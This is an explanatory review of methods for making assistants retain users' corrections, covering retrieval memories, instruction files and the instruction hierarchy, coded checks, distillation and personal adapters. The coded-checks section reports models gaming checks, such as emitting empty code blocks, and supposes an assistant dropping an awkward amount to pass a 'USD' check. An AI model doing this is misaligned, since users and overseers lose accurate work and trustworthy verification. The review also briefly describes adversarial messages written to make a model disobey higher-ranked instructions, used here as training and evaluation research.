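Researchers were storing users' corrections as text before ChatGPT existed. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) used a frozen model that wrote step-by-step plans for everyday goals. One plan, for seeing an alligator at the zoo, allowed driving before getting in the car. The system stored a user's comment, "Get in a car before driving", in a memory alongside the faulty plan. A second model was trained to turn such comments into specific edits. Given the right comment, it predicted exactly the right edit 38% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a version that got no feedback. Reusing old comments on new plans was much harder, and improved results by at most 7 percentage points in a controlled setting.

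*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) did without the second model because GPT-3 could use the feedback directly. When a user asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 gave one that sounds similar, "wood". The user explained that "similar to" meant similar in meaning, and the system stored the explanation with the question. When a later question resembled the first, the system added the explanation to the prompt. GPT-3 also had to state its interpretation of each question, so users could correct a misunderstanding without knowing the right answer.

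With simulated users, the memory raised accuracy on questions about words from 37% to 98%. Filling the prompt with recent feedback instead of searching the memory reached 80% and cost about three times as much. On word-unscrambling tasks, searching gave no advantage (90% against 91%).

The method assumes that similar questions lead to similar mistakes, and it worked less well for ethical judgements. Filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying while you are at a party both involve lying to authority, but the descriptions share hardly any words. Madaan and colleagues therefore trained a model to guess what feedback a new question would need, and searched the memory for entries that resembled the guess. Accuracy was 34.4% without a memory, 38.5% with an ordinary search and 45.2% with a search based on the guess. A system might find the "USD" rule in a similar way,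 by first predicting that the report would contain amounts and then searching for rules about amounts.

In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022) tested a memory with real people, but only eight, all from their own organisation. Their system, TeachMe, answered science questions and showed its reasoning, so that a user could find the false belief behind a wrong answer. If it concluded that a magnet can pick up a penny, for example, the user could add that magnets don't attract copper. Each person corrected the system on five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. The system's score on 26 related questions then rose from 38% to 55%. These corrections were facts about the world, so the test doesn't show that people can change an assistant's habits this way.

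In a larger test with simulated users, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the memory hadn't helped. In 27 of them, the necessary fact was in the memory but not in the search's top five results. The fact was missing from the memory in 12 cases, and the other 11 were failures of reasoning or scoring. Retrieved notes can also make answers worse. In the test with real people, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. When asked which animal breathes with gills, the system switched from salmon to penguins after it retrieved a note about animals that navigate by magnetic patterns.

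### Corrections inferred from edits

Users often fix a draft themselves without explaining what was wrong with it. Gao and colleagues developed a framework called PRELUDE for learning from such edits, and an algorithm called CIPHER that puts it into practice:

1. When the user supplies a new document to summarise, CIPHER finds the most similar past documents, up to five of them.
2. A language model merges the preferences recorded for those documents into one description, and writes a draft to match.
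3. The user edits the draft. The cost of the edit is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced.
4. If the edit is small, CIPHER stores the description it used. If it is large, the language model infers a preference that would explain the changes, and CIPHER stores that.

Gao and colleagues ran this for 200 rounds with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the user. The simulated user preferred different styles for documents from different sources, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful stories for news articles. CIPHER had no access to a document's source, so it had to rely on the content.

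| What the assistant used | Cost of editing summaries | Cost of editing emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from past edits | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference, continually updated | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Preferences from the five most similar documents (best version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced the editing needed by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. For summaries, learning a single general preference was worse than learning nothing, because it applied one source's style to all the others. This supports storing corrections separately, each with the situation it came from. Preferences were also hard to infer from edits alone. For summaries, the version of CIPHER in the table inferred a preference that matched the right source about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

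CIPHER looks up a preference by the document that prompted it, not by the preference's wording. This could help with the "USD" rule, because a report on Beta resembles the earlier report on Acme, though neither resembles a sentence about currency labels. It wouldn't help with an email that quotes a price, because the email doesn't resemble the report. CIPHER's test suits this design, since the simulated user's preferences depended entirely on the kind of document. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues tried both approaches in TeachMe, and wording worked better: the right fact was in the top five 51.0% of the time when they indexed facts by wording, and 36.6% when they indexed them by the question that had prompted them.

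### Memory in current agents

Current systems differ mainly in how they organise their memory. Mem0 extracts short records from conversations, Zep links its records in a graph, and Letta's agents move notes in and out of the context themselves. Much recent work tries to make this more efficient. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat and Desmond, 2026) presents GraphMemory, which retrieves only the relevant part of a graph. It performs about as well as the other systems in the paper's comparison and uses 81–85% fewer tokens to build its memory.

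Tablan and colleagues tested how much an agent with frozen weights can learn from corrections. Their agent attempted 97 tasks with simulated bank customers, four times each. After a failure, it saw the correct sequence of actions once and wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". It stored each rule with a question that a future agent might ask during a task, so that searches could match the question.

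The corrections raised Mistral Large's success rate to 2.6 times what it was without a memory, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 24.8% to 39.7%. The agents without a memory could already search the bank's 700 or so policy documents, so the gain came from the stored rules. Each model also did better with rules the other had written than with none. Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and Sonnet's by 6.6. This is good evidence for Letta's claim that memories can outlive a model.

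This result is weaker evidence that the analyst's corrections would carry over from Acme to Beta. The agents faced the same 97 tasks again, so they could succeed by remembering the solution to each one. The corrections were also always right, whereas a real user will sometimes be wrong.

Letta has since qualified its position. In *Memory Models* (June 2026), it says that language models use context very well but "do not reliably create durable context for future tasks", so an agent's memory can deteriorate over time. It proposes training specialised models to write and manage memories. The user's corrections would still be stored as text, but the models would learn the general skill of managing them through training.

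### Retrieval against personal adapters

Salemi and Zamani (2025) compared retrieval directly with training in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They tested FlanT5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights, on the seven tasks of the LaMP benchmark. For retrieval, they put four of a person's past records into the context. For training, they gave each person a LoRA adapter trained only on that person's records, for a total of 37,560 adapters.

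| Method | Average improvement over the unpersonalised model |
|---|---|
| One adapter per user | 1.07% |
| Retrieval | 14.92% |
| Both together | 15.98% |

The averages combine tasks with very different gains. Retrieval raised accuracy from 50.2% to 67.2% at identifying which paper a researcher had cited, but hardly improved the titles the model suggested for academic papers. These retrieval results come from a method that chooses the most suitable search for each request. Plain keyword search reached only 62.6% on the citation task.

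The adapters had a disadvantage on that task because the records contained no examples of choosing between citations. Salemi and Zamani trained them to write abstracts from titles instead, and accuracy never rose above 50.6%. Tan and colleagues got much larger gains from adapters, with a model already trained on each task and users with long histories. The 1.07% is therefore a poor guide to what adapters can do under better conditions.

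The more records a person had, the more likely adapters were to help and the less likely retrieval was. Salemi and Zamani suggest that adapters need more data than most people have, and that the right records are harder to find in a large collection. A new user with a handful of corrections would do better with retrieval, but its advantage may shrink for someone who corrects an assistant for years. Salemi and Zamani counted only whether each person's result got better or worse, so their analysis doesn't show how large these effects are.

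A more basic objection is that LaMP measures imitation, whereas people correct an assistant because they want it to do something different. The analyst's old reports may all lack "USD" next to the amounts, in which case retrieving them or training on them would encourage the mistake. Deng's newer comparison, in which adapters reproduced authors' styles better than retrieval did, has the same limitation.

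*Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rewriting stored text may work better than searching it. The method starts with a written profile of everything known about a user's preferences. A language model then rewrites the profile for each kind of task, leaving out whatever is irrelevant. In tests on 13 tasks with three models, including GPT-5-mini, the rewritten profiles beat keyword retrieval in 36 of the 39 combinations of task and model. They beat the full profile in 33, at less than a quarter of its length. But rewriting can lose a correction. In a check on one dataset, the rewritten profiles left out about a sixth of the relevant evidence in the full ones.

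## The case for fixed instructions and coded checks

If the assistant reads the full list of corrections every time, none can be lost in a search or summary. People who favour fixed instructions think most personalisation needs nothing more elaborate. For corrections too important to leave to the model, they would have a program check the output.

### Personalisation as settings

Tian Pan's May 2026 essay, *Personalization Belongs in a Dotfile, Not a Vector Store*, argues for fixed instructions. A dotfile is a small settings file that programmers use to configure their editors and command-line tools. A vector store is a database of embeddings that a retrieval memory searches. Pan thinks that product teams build vector stores when their users only want shorter replies, bullet points or no emoji. These users have already stated their preferences, so the assistant doesn't need to infer them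 from the users' history.

By Pan's test, a preference belongs in the file if a user can express it in one sentence. "Never use emoji" passes, as do both of the analyst's corrections, but the assistant would need examples or training to manage "Write more like our senior engineers do".

As with a retrieval memory, the analyst can read and edit such a file, and changes apply from the next request. Each change also has an author and a date, so if the reports start to look different, the analyst can find the change responsible and undo it. Settings can be layered so that the user's choice overrides the team's, and the team's overrides the company's.

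Pan would use named settings with a few permitted values, such as "tone: terse", instead of a page of free text. Each value would add a short, tested paragraph of instructions. Developers could then rerun a set of sample requests after every change to check, for instance, that a report on Beta contains QRR and one on a corner shop doesn't. But corrections often don't fit settings designed in advance. Few developers would think to offer a setting for which revenue measure to use with enterprise clients, so the QRR rule would probably end up as free text anyway.

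Pan estimates that settings cover 70% of personalisation, but gives no data. Pan also claims that behaviour stays the same as long as the configuration does. That is roughly true of ordinary software, but a language model may follow an instruction in one answer and miss it in the next, and its developer may replace it with a new version.

Many programmers already do something similar, though mostly with free text. The makers of coding agents recommend a project instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 open-source projects have one.

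### Which instruction wins

A conversation reaches the model as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages mostly from the person typing. Tool messages contain the output of programs such as a web search. The application adds the fixed instructions to this list in every request. It also sets the labels, so a user can't give an instruction more authority by writing "system message" above it.

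OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source. Nobody can override some rules. System, developer and user instructions rank below these, in that order, followed by guidelines, which are defaults that are easily overridden. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user's request to be roasted, which should generally override the default against abuse. Tool output and quoted text have no authority of their own. If two instructions have the same rank, the later one takes precedence. If the QRR rule and "annual figures this time" both count as user instructions, the analyst gets annual figures.

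Pan's layers seem to work the other way round, since the most specific one wins. But the ranking is for conflicts that reach the model, while Pan's program settles any conflict between settings beforehand and gives the model only the winning setting.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the sources from highest to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that source i would accept, then:

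Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

The symbol ∩ means overlap. Suppose a developer requires every report to fit on one page and the analyst wants "USD" next to every amount. Some reports satisfy both, so the model should write one of those. If the developer instead requires bare numbers because another program will read them, no report satisfies both, and the model should leave out "USD".

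To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5-Mini instructions that a short program could grade, such as "Output must be valid JSON" (a standard data format). A second model wrote lower-ranking messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini disobey, revising its drafts after testing them on GPT-5-Mini. Reinforcement learning then rewarded GPT-5-Mini for obeying the higher-ranking instruction. On separate tests, its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 for conflicts between system and user, and from 0.83 to 0.95 for conflicts between developer and user. For conflicts between system and developer, it stayed at 0.86. The training also lowered the model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older model, o1, from 0.71 to 0.66.

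The ranking is therefore a learned tendency, and its strength differs greatly between models. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 models on conflicting instructions. In one set of tests, average compliance ranged from 55.7% to 80.5% depending on the conditions, while one model, Qwen 3 235B, stayed at or below about 11%. Reliable ranking also has a drawback for someone with personal corrections, because the model will more reliably discard them when they clash with the developer's instructions.

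### How many instructions a model can follow

A list of instructions that is always present tends to grow. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words, with a separate instruction for each word. Given all 500 instructions, even the best model followed only 68% of them.

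That limit has since risen a lot. In *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, the software company Arize repeated the test around May 2026 and found that new models could include all 500 words, so it had to extend the list into the thousands. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to drop words at about 750. At 5,000 words, Claude Opus 4.7 included about half and GPT-5.5 included 99%.

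Including a word is an unusually easy instruction because the model only has to do it once, whereas the "USD" rule applies to every amount. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with one to twelve rules at a time. The rules were drawn from 36 types that a program can check, such as writing an exact number of paragraphs, avoiding a letter or putting sentences in alphabetical order. When given seven rules, GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, followed all of them in less than half of its answers. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

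Many of these rules are puzzles that would never come up in a client report, so seven isn't a realistic limit for the analyst. Still, the model that handled 5,000 words struggled with seven rules of another kind, so the number of instructions means little unless we know what they require. Each added rule reduced compliance with rules about a text's structure twice as much as compliance with rules about its vocabulary.

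*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews tests closer to everyday use. In AgentIF, from 2025, the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the long instructions taken from real agent applications. In AdvancedIF, which used expert-written conversations with up to 20 criteria each, GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of conversations, as judged by another model.

### The arithmetic of fifty rules

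Suppose the analyst's list grows to 50 rules and the model follows each one 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that an answer follows all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. But the average answer would break only one rule (50 × 0.02 = 1), and almost nine in ten of the faulty answers would break only one or two. The analyst might not mind that, unless one of the mistakes is the wrong revenue figure.

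The calculation assumes that the 98% stays the same as the list grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules never changed, including a word range, a number of paragraphs and a closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. The table compares Claude Sonnet 5's results with what they would have been if the model had followed each rule as reliably as it did with ten rules.

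| Number of rules | Answers that followed every rule | Expected at the ten-rule rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% |

The decline occurred even though the added rules were the easier kind. With 80 rules, none of the five models wrote a perfect answer more than 2% of the time. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5, so neither place is generally better.

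Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, found the same problem in older models. They measured how often a model followed each rule alone, then multiplied those rates to predict how often it would follow ten at once. The predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average. When they used rates measured with all ten rules present, the error fell to 2 points. In a coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed within a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% when there were five others.

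Treating failures as independent is therefore a fair approximation, provided the rates come from the full list. Vasileva found an average correlation between failures of only 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature of the text, since an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule about the number of sentences. Likewise, if the assistant mistakes Beta for a small business, all the analyst's rules about enterprise clients fail. This clustering concentrates the failures in fewer answers, so more answers are perfect than the formula predicts.

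An average can also hide a rule that the model never follows. If the model always follows 49 rules and never follows the fiftieth, the average is still 98%, but no answer follows all 50. On the other hand, all 50 rules seldom apply at once. If only eight apply to the report on Beta, and the model still follows each one 98% of the time, it will follow all eight in about 85% of answers.

### Fading in long conversations

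Compliance also declines as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using instructions from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns." When the user gave one instruction at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% from the first turn to the last. It fell by 38% with three instructions at the start, and by 63% when instructions arrived one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best model, and its accuracy fell by up to 12%, 25% and 40% in the same three settings. The other ten were open-weight models, some small, so the strongest assistants may decline less.

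In this test the user gave each instruction once, in the chat. An application that keeps a fixed list can repeat it at any point. Kutomanov describes an earlier benchmark, MMMT-IF, in which requirements accumulated over 20 turns. Repeating them all at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points. The repetition takes up more context, but it needs no effort from the user. It also keeps instructions from being lost when a conversation becomes too long for the model. In ChatGPT, OpenAI then cuts parts of the conversation, and the user may not know which.

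A similar decline happens within a single long answer. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) tested seven models on rules for replacing one word with another. All seven followed the rules less well towards the end of the answer, and did worse on rules further down the list. A long client report might therefore use "USD" in its opening pages but not later. Repeating the list before the model starts writing may not prevent that.

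### Do instruction files help coding agents?

Gloaguen and colleagues tested project instruction files with four coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The agents worked on 300 tasks from well-known projects that had no such file and 138 tasks from 12 smaller projects whose developers had written one. In both sets, the agents also worked with model-generated files.

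The files barely affected how often the agents' code passed its tests. Success rates fell by 0.5% and 2% with the generated files and rose by 2.4% with the developers' own, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files raised costs by more than 20%, and the developers' files by up to 19%. Many files contained an overview of the project, but this didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

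However, the agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Most personalised corrections only need to be followed, since the analyst doesn't expect "USD" to make the figures more accurate. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to requirements an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions. By that standard, the QRR rule belongs in the file and a description of the analyst's company probably doesn't.

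### What a program can check

A coded check handles cases where the model reads an instruction but doesn't follow it. For the "USD" rule, a program could search the finished draft for numbers with a dollar sign or the word "dollars" and check that each has "USD" next to it. It could then return the draft to the model with a list of the numbers missing the label, or insert the label itself. The program must recognise both "$5m" and "five million dollars", and ignore years, page numbers and sums in euros.

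No such program can verify that an explanation is tactful. A script could ban words like "obviously", but an explanation can be tactless without them, so Vasileva left tone out of the tests. A second language model can judge tact, although it will make mistakes. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to prompts with ten instructions, it accepted 65.7% of the answers as fully compliant, while a program accepted 21.3%. Newer models do better when they judge one instruction at a time. In a trial by Canaverde and colleagues, GPT-oss-120B recognised 98.8% of violations, but it also rejected 11.5% of the answers that complied.

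*StateGate* (2026), a method for shortening agents' instructions without changing their behaviour, includes a formula for combining programs with the model's own judgement:

overall compliance = (1 − δ)ᵐ × q₁ × q₂ × …

In this formula, m is the number of rules that programs enforce, δ is the small chance that any one of those rules fails, and each q is the rate at which the model follows one of the remaining rules. Suppose programs enforce 40 of the analyst's 50 rules, and each of these holds in 99.9% of answers. If the model follows each of the other ten 98% of the time, overall compliance is 0.999⁴⁰ × 0.98¹⁰, or about 79%, compared with 36% without the programs. About five in six of the remaining failures come from the ten rules that no program can check.

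This assumes that a failed check leads to a corrected answer. A program that inserts "USD" itself will usually correct the answer, but a model that tries again may not. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt, they gained only about two-fifths as much as they would have from five independent attempts, because they kept making the same mistakes. Asking models to review their own answers raised the share of perfect answers by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and didn't help Claude Opus 4.7 at all. But a coded check can show the model exactly which rule it broke. Zhou and colleagues found that coding agents complied with 55.0% of applicable preferences when they had all the rules in context, and with 70.1% when they had rules with checks.

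Models can also pass a check without doing what the user wanted. One of Vasileva's rules required blocks of code, and in 82.4% of the answers that passed, the blocks were empty. An assistant could satisfy the "USD" check by leaving an awkward amount out of the report. The checking program may also be wrong. Guo and colleagues tested each of their grading programs on answers that should pass and answers that should fail, then reviewed the programs by hand because errors could still get through.

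Programs can handle conditions and exceptions if they have the facts in a usable form. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares a rule-following program with leading language models on rules that have chains of exceptions. The model failures it recorded in March 2026 had largely disappeared by a later version of the paper, which added 20 harder cases. The program's advantage in working out which rule applies may therefore shrink as models improve, but the program will still give the same verdict every time. A program could enforce the QRR rule if the analyst's company had a database that marked enterprise clients and the report gave QRR in a labelled field.

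## The case for dividing corrections among the three

A program can check for "USD", which a search tends to miss, but would struggle with the QRR rule, which a search can find. This suggests deciding separately where each correction should go. A correction can also start as text, which is easy to edit, and move into the weights once it has proved stable.

*Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this view. It proposes keeping changeable, high-risk items in a text store and stable ones in the weights. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a user's long-term traits in an adapter and leaving the context free for immediate needs. Neither proposal includes coded checks, which a full division would add for rules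 that a program can test.

### Fast and slow memory

The idea of moving memories from one store to another comes from neuroscience. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out the theory of complementary learning systems, drawing partly on the successes and failures of artificial neural networks. According to the theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records particular experiences quickly. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. Replaying recent experiences, typically during sleep, gradually transfers them to the neocortex in a process called consolidation. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) explains that the brain would need both stores because the fast one can hold an exact record without overwriting older knowledge, while the slow one can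 generalise.

In an assistant, the text store would correspond to the hippocampus and the weights to the neocortex. The QRR correction would go into a note as soon as the analyst gave it, and would be trained into the weights after it had held for some months and for several clients. But the analogy doesn't prove that assistants need consolidation. A written rule doesn't fade, and the model can reread it word for word as often as needed, so the reasons for moving a memory in a brain may not apply to a text file.

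### Context distillation

The usual way to move a written rule into the weights is context distillation. A model with the rule in its context (the teacher) answers a set of requests, and a model without the rule (the student) is trained to give the same answers. When the student is a copy of the teacher, this is a form of self-distillation. For the QRR rule, the requests should include small businesses as well as enterprise clients. The teacher would use QRR only for the enterprise clients, so the student would also be trained on cases where the rule doesn't apply.

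This basic version has a weakness. The student practises on the teacher's answers, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore let the student write first:

1. The student answers a request without the rule.
2. The teacher reads the same request and answer with the rule in its context. At each point in the answer, it calculates how probable each possible next token is.
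3. A formula measures the gap between the teacher's probabilities and the student's.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the gap, and the process repeats with new requests.

At each point in the answer, the gap is:

gap = Σ p(student) × log [ p(student) / p(teacher) ]

Σ means a sum over the possible next tokens. Suppose a report has reached the words "revenue of" and only two tokens can follow. The student gives "$" a probability of 0.8 and "USD" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the gap is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If training raises the student's probability of "USD" to 0.85, the gap falls to about 0.01. SDPO, the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, makes the same comparison but uses the user's next message instead of the rule.

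Ye and colleagues tested the method on system prompts written to improve answers to medical questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models in the last two columns no longer had the prompt in their context.

| Model | No prompt | Prompt in context | Basic distillation | Student writes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
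| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

The trained models did better without the prompt than the original models did with it. This is probably partly because training gave them practice on questions like those in the test, with 6,400 answers over 50 rounds of 128. The scores measure medical accuracy, not how well the models followed any particular instruction in the prompt.

Two other results are relevant to how to consolidate a correction. On a box-pushing puzzle, the student succeeded 53.9% of the time when the teacher's weights stayed fixed, but only 18.8% when the teacher changed along with the student. When Ye and colleagues gave a model its raw past attempts at maths problems, its accuracy fell from 75.1% to 70.5%, whereas general lessons drawn from such attempts raised it to 77.4%. The second result supports turning a conversation into a clear written rule before training on it.

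### Consolidation during "sleep"

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. The paper's model alternates between taking in information and "sleeping", which has two stages. In the first, before new learning overwrites a fast-changing part of the model, distillation copies what that part holds into newly added weights in a slower-changing part. The other weights stay frozen to protect older knowledge. In the second, called dreaming, the model generates its own practice material and learns to produce the kind that improves its results.

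In one test, the model answered questions about a passage it could no longer see. It scored 31.9% before learning the passage, 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.9% after sleep. Without dreaming, which generates practice material, it scored only 35.7%, so most of the gain came from that material. A one-sentence correction would presumably need practice cases too.

In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), a model goes over its recent context several times and stores it in fast-changing weights, then clears the context. More passes gave better results, especially on problems that needed more reasoning. Neither sleep paper tested corrections from users.

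As a useful safeguard, Li and colleagues' system deletes an item from the text store only if the retrained model can answer test questions about it without retrieval. For the QRR rule, a developer could ask for reports on an unfamiliar enterprise client and on a corner shop, and delete the stored note only if both reports were right.

In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of the two stores for individual users. They distilled notes from each user's conversations into a personal adapter, then put 1,438 questions to the assistants of eight simulated users. The adapter answered 59.9% correctly, compared with 47.8% for retrieval and 51.9% when the context held as many notes as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same material reached only 36.9%, so the training method made a large difference.

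Fang and colleagues then combined the adapter with the text store. The adapter answers first, and a checker compares its answer with the stored notes. If the notes don't support the answer, the model writes a new one from the notes without the adapter. This added 6.2 points, a larger gain than adapters brought to retrieval in Salemi and Zamani's comparison. But the questions were mostly about what users had told the assistant, and it is easier to check whether a model has recalled a fact than whether it has followed a correction.

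### An adapter from a written profile

Distillation still requires a training run for each user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a hypernetwork, as *DPPM* does. Its system, Profile-to-PEFT, turns a written profile of the user into an embedding. The profile is usually a summary of the user's history plus two relevant past records. The hypernetwork, trained on many other users, then converts the embedding into the weights of a LoRA adapter.

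A hypernetwork generated an adapter in 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds to train one. Training the hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours, so it would save time overall only after roughly 1,450 users. On classification tasks, the generated adapters averaged 58.0% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for individually trained adapters, 57.5% with the user's full history in the context, and 50.5% without personalisation. The generated adapters were therefore only slightly more accurate than using the history in the context, and these are LaMP tasks, which test imitation.

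Augenstein and colleagues, most of them at Google, built a similar system to run on phones, using examples of a user's writing. On product reviews and Reddit posts, its output came closer to the user's own text for more than three quarters of users in almost every set-up. They warn that it would serve unusual users badly, because it relies on users being similar to the people in its training data. This seriously limits its use for corrections, because people often correct an assistant when they want something that most users don't.

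### Sorting six corrections

Someone who favours dividing corrections might sort six of the analyst's corrections like this. The sorting is a proposal, not an experimental result.

| Correction | How often it applies | Conditional? | Can code check it? | When it may change | Cost of an error | Proposed place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put "USD" next to every dollar amount | Nearly every report | No | Yes | Rarely | Small | Coded check |
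| Use QRR for enterprise clients | Many reports | Yes | Only with client data | Within a year or so | Large | Fixed instruction |
| Call Acme's customers "members" | A few reports | Yes | Mostly | If Acme changes its wording | Small | Retrieval memory |
| Put bad news first, in a plain tone | Nearly every report | No | No | Rarely | Small | Fixed instruction, then weights |
| Never email a client without approval | Every client email | No | Yes | Rarely | Very large | Coded check |
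| Mark figures "provisional" until the audit ends | Every report for two months | Yes | Yes | On a known date | Large | Fixed instruction with an end date, plus a check |

The "USD" rule goes into a coded check because a program can insert the label itself. The approval rule also goes into code, but because a mistake would have serious consequences. The program would hold every client email until the analyst approved it, even if the model ignored the rule.

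A search would often find the QRR rule, but one miss could show a client the wrong revenue figure, so the rule stays in every context. If the company later marks enterprise clients in a database, a coded check can back up the rule. The Acme rule suits retrieval because it rarely applies, any relevant request is likely to mention Acme, and a miss would be embarrassing at worst.

Only the tone correction is a good candidate for training into the weights. It applies almost everywhere, no program can test it well, it should last for years, and an occasional lapse does little harm. It would still start as text, so that the analyst could refine the wording before anyone trained on it. The "provisional" rule should never go into the weights, since it may expire too soon to justify the training.

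*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also sorts feedback before learning from it, but puts general requirements and conditional refinements into separate adapters.

### What it costs to keep rules as text

The analyst's first two corrections cost almost nothing to reread, but if the list grows to 60 rules of 25 tokens each, it will add 1,500 tokens to every call (each time the application sends the model a context to process). An agent may make dozens of calls for one task, so 200 calls a day is plausible. The rules would then add 300,000 tokens a day, which would cost 90 cents at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens.

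The real cost can be much lower, because the model doesn't have to process the same opening text from scratch each time. As a model reads, it calculates intermediate numbers for every token. With prompt caching, a provider saves these numbers and reuses them when a later call begins with exactly the same text. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the first call costs the same as 1,500 full-price tokens and each of the other 199 costs the same as 150. The total is equivalent to 31,350 full-price tokens, or about 9 cents a day. If the saved numbers expire and the provider has to calculate them 20 times a day, the total rises to 57,000 tokens.

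Under the same assumptions, caching can make including all 60 rules cheaper than retrieving eight for each call. Retrieving eight would add only 200 tokens per call, or 40,000 a day, but the selection changes each time, so it usually can't be reused. The saving from caching depends on putting the rules before anything that varies, since a change near the start of the context forces the model to process everything after it again. Caching doesn't free any space in the context or make the model follow the rules better.

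Adding text to the context also slows each request. Tan, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 40 milliseconds per request with a generated adapter, 67 with a written profile in the context and 462 with the user's full history. Most of the saving therefore came from leaving out the long history, so speed is a weak reason to train any of 60 short rules into the model.

### When two copies disagree

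Dividing corrections creates a problem that no single method has. Suppose developers train the QRR rule into an adapter and keep the note as a backup. If the analyst then switches to annual figures and edits the note, the adapter will still bias the model towards QRR, in conflict with the note.

Storing a correction in two places can cause errors even when the copies agree. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, distilled instructions and hints into models, then put the same text back into the context. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 set-ups. After distillation, Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.8% of medical questions correctly without the prompt, but 65.3% with it. Restoring the prompt turned 15.7% of its correct answers into wrong ones. This is probably because distillation trains the model only for contexts without the text, which leaves its behaviour with the text uncontrolled.

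The remedy adds a second training goal of giving the same answers whether or not the text is there. For Llama-3.2-3B, it cut the share of correct answers that turned wrong from 15.7% to 1.6%, and it reduced such harm in 12 of the 14 set-ups. But a model trained to answer the same way with or without the old rule might also respond less to an edited rule. The experiments didn't test this.

Deleting the note after training would remove the conflict, but it would also remove the copy that the analyst can read and edit. Developers could instead keep the note as a record outside the context and retrain whenever it changes. Keeping the trained corrections in an adapter also helps, because developers can remove or replace an adapter without disturbing the original model, as *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) points out.

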